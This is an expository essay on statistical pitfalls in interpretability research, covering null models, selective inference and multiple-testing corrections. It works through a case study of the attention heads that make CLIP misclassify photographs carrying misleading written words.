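- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay random, and training only determines when each feature is active.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine when a feature is active, and training sets the thresholds and directions.
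- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model. "One-feature accuracy" is how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test measures attempts to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in. Its score is the average of how often that fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

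| SAE | Variance explained | One-feature accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. This score measures how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its description. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not a case against SAEs.

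The soft-frozen SAE is the closest match, but it is not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore move each feature considerably towards something meaningful, and it can also set the encoder freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of coming within reach of an arbitrary true direction, but their calculation concerns exact alignment.

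The strictly frozen SAEs are better null models, and they do clearly worse than the trained SAE on causal editing. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the target fact and always preserves the others. One SAE that had collapsed and explained none of the variance in another language model scored 0.485. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above the 0.5 baseline, while the frozen decoder scores 0.05 above it. One-feature accuracy separates them much less well, because with 73,728 features to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

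Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences statistically, using three training runs per SAE. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better on one-feature accuracy in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. They therefore usually had an advantage, though "nearly matched" fairly describes many of the scores.

#### The comparison on CLIP

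The evidence for vision models is less decisive. Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on four layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 with untrained SAEs of the same design. They chose features active on fewer than 0.1% of images and displayed photographs from four levels of each feature's activity, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They compared the features only by eye, without scores or interventions.

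Joseph and colleagues provide some quantitative evidence with an experiment on blond hair, in which suppressing selected features helped and suppressing random ones did not. But the random features came from the same trained SAE, so this control tests whether selecting the features matters, not whether training the SAE does. One could test the effect of training by fitting frozen SAEs to CLIP's activations, selecting features from them in the same way, and repeating the experiment.

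### Testing a region that the model chose

Significance tests have a related problem when the model's output determines what is tested. Suppose a ViT's attention map highlights a region of a brain scan, and a researcher wants to know whether the region's difference from the rest of the scan is more than noise. An ordinary test would be valid if someone had chosen the region before seeing the scan, but not when the region comes from an attention map computed from the same pixels.

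A ViT might attend to the region with the most unusual brightness, even in a scan of pure noise. If the scan has ten separate regions, testing that region's brightness at the 5% level gives a false positive 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the time. The rate is 5% for a region chosen in advance.

Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, correct for this with selective inference, a set of methods for testing hypotheses that the data suggested. They treat each pixel as a true brightness plus Gaussian noise. The attention region consists of the pixels whose rollout score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is above 0.6. The null hypothesis is that the average true brightness is the same inside and outside this region. The test then has four steps:

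1. Compute z, the difference in average observed brightness divided by its standard error.
2. Create versions of the scan in which this difference is larger or smaller but the rest of the noise is unchanged.
3. Run the ViT on these versions and find the set S of z values for which it would choose exactly the same region.
4. Compute the p-value using only outcomes in S:

p = P(|Z| > |z|, given that Z is in S)

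Here Z has a standard normal distribution. Suppose z is 2.5, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.012. If the ViT would choose this region only when z is above 2.2, the corrected p-value is 0.0062/0.0139 = 0.45, because about 45% of the values of Z above 2.2 are also above 2.5. If the ViT would choose the same region for any z above −1, the choice depends much less on the contrast, and the corrected p-value is 0.007.

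Finding S is the difficult part because attention is a complicated function of the pixels. Shiraishi and colleagues search a grid of z values and make the grid finer where an attention score is close to the threshold. They prove that the error shrinks as the grid gets finer and wider, but in practice they estimate the spacing with rules of thumb.

#### Error rates and power

Researchers measured false positives on images of pure noise, using at least 1,000 images per setting, image sizes from 64 to 4,096 pixels, and four sizes of ViT. The corrected test kept the false positive rate to the chosen 5%, but the ordinary test and a permutation test that scrambled the pixels and reran the ViT both exceeded it.

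A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of possible tests, also controlled false positives but greatly reduced power (the chance of detecting a real difference). An image of 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, so z must be about 19 to be significant. The corrected test had much higher power than Bonferroni at every signal strength tested, from 1 to 4 standard deviations of the noise.

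On a brain scan with a tumour, the ordinary and corrected p-values were both 0.000. On a scan without one, the ordinary p-value was still 0.000, but the corrected one was 0.801. In the other examples, the corrected values were also small with a tumour and large without one. However, the guarantee depends on the noise. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% for several other noise distributions but was too high for one skewed type.

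Shiraishi and colleagues describe the result as evidence about the ViT's decision-making, but the hypothesis they test is about the image. A significant result shows that the attended pixels differ in brightness from the rest, which makes sense for tumours that appear bright. It does not show that the ViT used those pixels for its diagnosis, so a claim that the ViT relies on a region still needs a test that changes the pixels there.

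### Testing 384 heads at once

A researcher who searches a ViT for a head that responds to text faces the same selection problem on a larger scale. ViT-L has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads. Suppose none of them is related to text, and the researcher tests each for a correlation with text at the 5% level. On average, about 19 heads (0.05 × 384) will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95³⁸⁴, or about three in a billion. Testing every head for 20 such concepts would produce about 384 false discoveries on average.

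With 384 heads to test, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/384 ≈ 0.00013 for each head, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery at or below 5%. The lowest possible p-value from a comparison with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), so the comparison needs at least 7,679 random networks.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the heads that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/384, and accepts the first k heads. If the tenth-smallest value is 0.001, at least ten heads pass, because the limit for k = 10 is 0.0013. A researcher can also choose a few heads on one set of images and test only those on another. With five chosen heads, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01.

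An effect can remain statistically significant after correction and still be trivial. With 50,000 images, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.025, although it accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in a head's output. Because writing changes the pixels, the output of almost any head, even in an untrained ViT, will correlate slightly with the presence of writing in an image. Zero correlation is therefore often the wrong null hypothesis.

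### Dead salmon and the choice of null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reproduces the mistake using BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a sentence was positive. The usual corrections for multiple tests should remove these correlations.

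They don't remove a harder problem. A probe on a random network can do much better than guessing because information from the input survives random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures how much of a probe's success this explains by comparing each trained model with 100 versions whose weights, or some of them, are random:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
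|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Every layer better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of a named place, from Pythia-160m | Every layer much better | Final layers clearly better |

For locations, the random versions kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. These alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers kept it at about 45% or slightly raised it. Only the gap between the trained and random layers can be credited to what those layers learned.

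The same reasoning applies to a probe for writing in a ViT. Testing the probe on a model with fully random weights shows how much the architecture and the pixels provide. Randomising only some blocks shows what those blocks add, and using a partly trained model shows what later training adds. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activations and labels are associated. Randomly rotating a layer's activations tests whether a concept belongs to individual units, as in Bau and colleagues' experiment. Rotation doesn't help test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can read the rotated information equally well.

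Random weights are an easy baseline to beat, as the paper acknowledges. A head that responds to paper labels rather than to writing would probably beat them too, because an untrained head would have no such preference. The null model needed here is that the head responds to labels, which can be tested with blank ones.

### When several explanations fit equally well

More random models or more images can't help if two different explanations make the same predictions. The paper calls an interpretability task identifiable if exactly one explanation fits best. A task consists of a set of questions about the model, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. The best explanation e minimises

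L(e) = the average error of e's answers over the questions

In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If circuits are judged only on predicting the output for each X, then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error. This is the redundancy described in the discussion of circuits, and the paper proves that preferring small circuits doesn't resolve it. A and B are interchangeable, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between {A} and {B}.

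In this example, asking about interventions does identify a single circuit. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves out A and predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. When some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that still fit. If more than one remains, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For CLIP, this could mean reporting that either of two heads is enough to produce "piano", without naming one of them as the text-reading head.

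#### Objections

The paper argues that many improved interpretability methods, such as probes with limited capacity and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to researchers who may think interpretability needs better methods rather than more statistics. The reply is persuasive for false positives but less so for identifiability. In the example, the solution was a well-chosen intervention, and the paper acknowledges that finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

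A realist would object that a network runs one particular algorithm, even if current evidence fits several. The paper's argument allows for this, but a realist also needs evidence that singles out the algorithm. One could also reply that scientists routinely choose the simplest explanation that fits. Simplicity is often a useful guide, but it gives no way to choose between A and B.

A comparison with random interventions, like the one Gandelsman and colleagues made with random heads, would be necessary even if an explanation only had to be useful, as the pragmatic objection holds. An intervention based on the explanation might correct some of CLIP's mistakes, for example, but a random one might help by a similar amount.

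Under the framework, researchers may also choose questions that favour their own explanation, as long as they disclose the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers may therefore look through hundreds of attention maps for a head that seems to respond to text, provided they don't also use the images that suggested this role as evidence for it.

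## A claim tested several ways: the heads in CLIP that read text

Several groups have looked for text-reading heads in CLIP models. The fullest study is *Dyslexify* (ICLR 2026). When Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-B fell from 74.4% to 46.9%. They argue that a few attention heads in later layers carry the written word to the class token, which can make CLIP label the object with that word.

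This claim has four parts, and no single test covers them all: when the word reaches the class token, which heads respond to writing, that CLIP's mistake depends on those heads, and that the heads work by attending to patches.

### When the word reaches the class token

Hufe and colleagues trained two linear probes on the class token at each layer of five OpenCLIP models, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved sharply, and was over 99% accurate at the final layer of every model. Accuracy on both tasks rose after attention blocks and tended to fall after MLP blocks.

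Only attention moves information between tokens, so the architecture already implies that heads carry the word to the class token. The probes show in which layers this happens. They don't show where in the network CLIP recognises the word, because the patch tokens could have combined the letters into a word several layers earlier. They also don't show that CLIP uses the information.

### Ranking the heads by attention

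To find candidate heads, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs, in the lowest two rows of patches. For each head they computed

score = class token's attention to the text patches / its attention to all patches

and combined the results over the photographs. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve quickly only after the layers that contain them.

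Because the text was always in the same place, a head that attends to the bottom of every photograph would also score well. Computing the same score on the original photographs would identify such heads. The score also doesn't measure how much a head attends to patches rather than to the class token. Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to the text and 0.2 to the other patches, while another gives them 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. Both score 0.75, although the second barely attends to the text.

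For the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6 (counting from zero), the researchers separately measured total attention to the patches. It was higher on photographs with an added word, and it distinguished these from the originals with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887. Some of the originals also drew a lot of attention, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in them. This is better evidence that the head responds to writing than its score is, because nobody had added that text for the experiment. When an image contained little text, the head mostly attended to the class token.

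### Selecting heads by removing them

Hufe and colleagues then went down the ranking and removed heads by setting their contribution to the class token to zero. They selected a head only if removing it, in addition to those already selected, improved accuracy on the photographs with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had dropped by one percentage point, or when they had rejected ten heads in a row.

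The search selected 8 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in the four larger models. The 29 heads selected in ViT-L are 7.6% of its 384 heads. The paper gives this share as 10.1%, the largest it reports, because it counts 12 heads per layer in ViT-L instead of 16.

For comparison, the researchers blurred the words that a text detector found in the photographs. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100.

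| Model | Misleading words, intact | Heads removed | Text blurred | Both | Ordinary photographs, intact | Ordinary photographs, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 67.9% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 74.3% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-g | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
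| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Removing the heads raised accuracy by up to 22.06 points on photographs with misleading words and lowered it by less than 1 point on ordinary ones. This is strong evidence for the use claim about the heads as a set. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs with real notes stuck to objects, so the effect doesn't depend on computer-generated text.

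The blurred photographs serve as a control. Once the text is blurred, removing the heads changes accuracy by about one point at most, and usually lowers it. The gain from removal therefore depends on legible text and isn't just a general improvement in CLIP's classification. The accuracy gained by blurring the text is also a rough ceiling for the gain from removing the heads. Removal achieves 92% of that gain in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-g, so in the larger model much of the word's influence seems to reach the answer another way.

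Hufe and colleagues removed the selected heads together and didn't remove random heads for comparison, so the results don't show that each head matters.

### Changing the attention in steps

In the next experiment, Hufe and colleagues kept the selected heads but set the class token's attention to itself to a value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α. For example, if the class token in one head gives 0.4 of its attention to itself and 0.15 and 0.45 to two patches, setting α to 0.7 changes the patches' weights to 0.075 and 0.225.

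They tried eleven values from 0 to 1. As α rose, the written word became less probable and the correct object more probable. Lowering α made the misleading words more effective. Since α changes only the proportions in which the head mixes tokens, and not how it transforms each one, this result supports the part of the claim about attention to patches. The test also avoids a weakness of zero ablation, because at α = 1 the head still adds the class token's own transformed value.

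But the change applies to all patches equally, so it doesn't show that the text patches are the ones that matter. One could test this by reducing attention to only the text patches in one run and to the same number of other patches in another.

### A search that does not rank heads by attention

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues looked for text-reading heads in the last 20% of the layers. They trained a transcoder with a separate set of features for each head, and scored the features in two ways.

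The clarity score is the average CLIP similarity between the images on which a feature is most active. Features that respond to writing should score low, because their images may have nothing in common except the writing. The score requires no labels or added text.

The text attribution score uses photographs with added text. For patch j, the attribution to a feature is

αⱼ (gⱼ − Σₖ αₖgₖ)

where αⱼ is the attention weight and gⱼ measures how well the patch's transformed value matches the feature. The sum is the average match, weighted by attention. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to a text patch and 0.4 to another patch. If both match the feature equally well, both attributions are zero, despite the high attention to the text. If the matches are 2 and 0, the average is 1.2 and the text patch gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The final score compares the average positive attribution of the text patches with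 that of the other patches.

Liu, Ye and colleagues suppressed the chosen heads by setting α to 1, as in the last step of the graded experiment. They also ran the control missing from *Dyslexify*, suppressing 20 random sets of heads from the same layers, each as large as the set chosen by the clarity score. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on photographs to which an image editor had added misleading signs, speech balloons and other text.

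| Model | Heads chosen by clarity | Random heads, average | Random heads, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The chosen heads beat all 20 random sets in every model (p = 0.048 for each), though the margin in ViT-bigG is tiny. Some random sets probably did well because they happened to include text-reading heads. On ordinary photographs, the random sets lowered performance by 4 to 12 points on average, compared with at most 3.3 for the chosen heads.

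In an earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) suppressed 4, 15 or 24 heads in ViT-H/14. Accuracy on photographs with misleading text rose from 53.4% to 66.5%, 76.3% and 75.9%, respectively. Suppressing four heads produced more than half of the gain, and going from 15 to 24 brought no further improvement.

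### Whether the searches find the same heads

In ViT-B/16, the heads that Liu, Ye and colleagues suppressed include heads 7 and 8 in layer 10 and heads 1 and 11 in layer 11. *Dyslexify* ranks a head in layer 6 highest, but Liu, Ye and colleagues did not search that layer, so the two methods examined partly different heads. Neither paper reports how much the two sets of selected heads overlap, or whether either set includes the ViT-L head that TextSpan labelled "Letters".

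The two searches nevertheless have almost the same effect in ViT-B/16. Accuracy on the edited photographs rose from 54.6% to 73.5% when the *Dyslexify* heads were suppressed, 73.2% with the heads chosen by the clarity score and 74.2% with those chosen by text attribution. One explanation is that the sets share the late heads that matter most. Another is that the head in layer 6 adds a signal to the class token that makes the late heads attend to the text, so blocking either stage would be enough. One could test this second explanation by suppressing only the layer-6 head and checking whether the late heads attend less to the text.

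#### Evidence from connections

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD, their method for finding circuits of connections, to study the same mistake in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. They compared photographs with and without an added word to find circuits for 13 misleading words, such as "orange" and "church". They then estimated the direction in which the word shifts each component's output and weakened that direction along the circuit's connections.

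When each photograph had one large word on it, steering reduced the share that CLIP classified as the written word from 39.1% to 2.8%. The researchers report results at the steering strength that cut these errors by 90%, so the size of the fall mostly reflects that choice. The loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs is more informative. It was small in the test with one large word (57.0% to 55.8%) but larger in the test with text along the border of the image (57.1% to 49.9%).

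Steering random sets of connections reduced the errors less, and less consistently, for a similar loss of accuracy. Steering connections from outside the circuit didn't help until accuracy had dropped badly, and strongly steering those in the first half of the network made the errors more frequent.

The heads can't be compared with those from the other studies, because this model has a different patch size and different training data, and the paper doesn't list the heads in its circuits. Weakening only the connections into early layers prevented many of the errors. This result is compatible with the claim about late heads if the patch tokens process the writing first and the late heads then pass it on. The word enters the network with the pixels, so information about it has to pass through the early layers. Vi-CD's steering also changes the patch tokens, while *Dyslexify* changes only what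 the heads add to the class token.

### How far attention alone would have gone

Liu, Ye and colleagues suppressed each late head on its own and measured how much accuracy recovered on photographs with misleading text. They then computed the rank correlation between these causal effects and several scores for the same heads.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity score | 0.71 | 0.40 |
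| Gradient attribution to the text, without a transcoder | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Text attribution score | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The comparison doesn't include plain attention to the text, so it can't show how well attention would have predicted the effects. Even the best score leaves much of the ranking unexplained in ViT-H. Redundancy between heads may be part of the reason.

*Dyslexify* offers indirect evidence that its attention ranking is useful, since a useless ranking would have been unlikely to lead to sets of heads with large effects. But the method also had to test each head it considered and skip those whose removal didn't help, and the paper doesn't report how many it skipped. It never tested heads far down the ranking, so it could have missed a head that attends only modestly to the text but passes on a strong signal.

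Results on two photographs in the label-free study suggest that such heads exist. One photograph shows a boar beside a neon sign that reads "cauliflower", and the other shows a melon with a note that reads "pot". In head 7 of layer 10 and head 1 of layer 11, the attribution maps concentrated on the text, while the attention maps included distracting regions outside it. A researcher looking only at attention could have missed these heads. The results also show the division of labour mentioned earlier. Head 7 of layer 10 picked out "cauliflower" but not "pot", while head 11 of layer 11 picked out "pot" but only part of "cauliflower".

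The overall results also favour attribution, but less clearly. Averaged over five models, accuracy on the edited photographs was 76.7% with heads chosen by text attribution and 71.4% with *Dyslexify*. However, the methods differ in more than how they rank heads, and the amount of data used to choose the heads also affects accuracy. On one set of photographs with sticky notes, ViT-H reached 53.9% when Liu, Ye and colleagues ran *Dyslexify*, compared with 72.2% in the original paper, which used more data.

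Models built to transcribe documents show a similar gap between attention and causal evidence. In *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), when MinerU2.5 wrote "Forbidden" in a table, 50.1% of the attention that one head gave to image patches went to the right place. When the researchers removed the 20 heads most associated with that task, the model wrote "Allowed" instead. The paper notes that this error can't be attributed to the one head, however well its attention matches the text.

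### Do the heads only read text?

If the heads read text, removing them should also make CLIP worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested this by asking CLIP to choose the word in a picture from a list. Removing the heads lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the list. This supports the name "text-reading heads" better than the gain on misleading photographs does, because it confirms a prediction about a different task.

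Other controls suggest the name may be too narrow. Liu, Ye and colleagues replaced the words they had added with scrambled letters and recomputed the text attribution scores. The ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed only moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The score therefore detects heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it makes sense.

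They also replaced the strip of text with a blank border. In ViT-H/14, the resulting scores predicted the heads' causal effects poorly. In ViT-B/16, they predicted the effects about as well as scores based on real words, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57, so some of the heads chosen in that model may respond to borders in general. The fixed position of the text in *Dyslexify* creates the same kind of problem. "Reads text" is therefore a safer description of the heads in ViT-H/14 than of those in ViT-B/16.

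Small losses on ordinary photographs don't rule out other functions either, because ImageNet-100 may not test them. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Removing the 10% of heads that scored highest on a text-reading test destroyed the model's performance on that task, while removing the same number of randomly chosen late heads did less damage. But two of the top heads attended to a subtitle when the model had to transcribe it and to a cartoon mouse when the question was about the animal. CLIP's image encoder receives no question, so its heads can't switch tasks this way, but a head could still carry both words and other visual details.

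### Other routes for the written word

CLIP can still read after the selected heads are removed. In the test with word lists, ViT-H chose the right word from the shorter list 51.3% of the time without the *Dyslexify* heads, compared with 63.5% when intact. In the July study by Liu, Ye and colleagues, the five models still classified 7% to 13% of the edited photographs by the written word after the intervention, compared with 31% to 37% before it. With 100 classes, few of these errors are likely to be due to chance. The remaining influence could come from heads the searches missed, or from neighbouring heads compensating for the selected ones.

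Text in an image can also affect a model's output through the patch tokens. *Dyslexify* leaves these unchanged, which is enough for zero-shot classification from the class token, but many vision-language models pass the patch tokens to a language model. In their November study, Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore set the whole output of selected heads to zero in the image encoders of such models. In Gemma-3 12B, this raised accuracy on the easiest questions with misleading text from 50.7% to 51.7%, but removing random heads raised it to 51.8%. Removing the chosen heads gave better results than removing random ones only on the hardest questions (46.9% against 46.0%). In InternVL3.5 8B, removing the chosen heads had almost no effect. The evidence for a small set of text-reading heads is therefore much stronger for CLIP's class token than for models that use all the patches.
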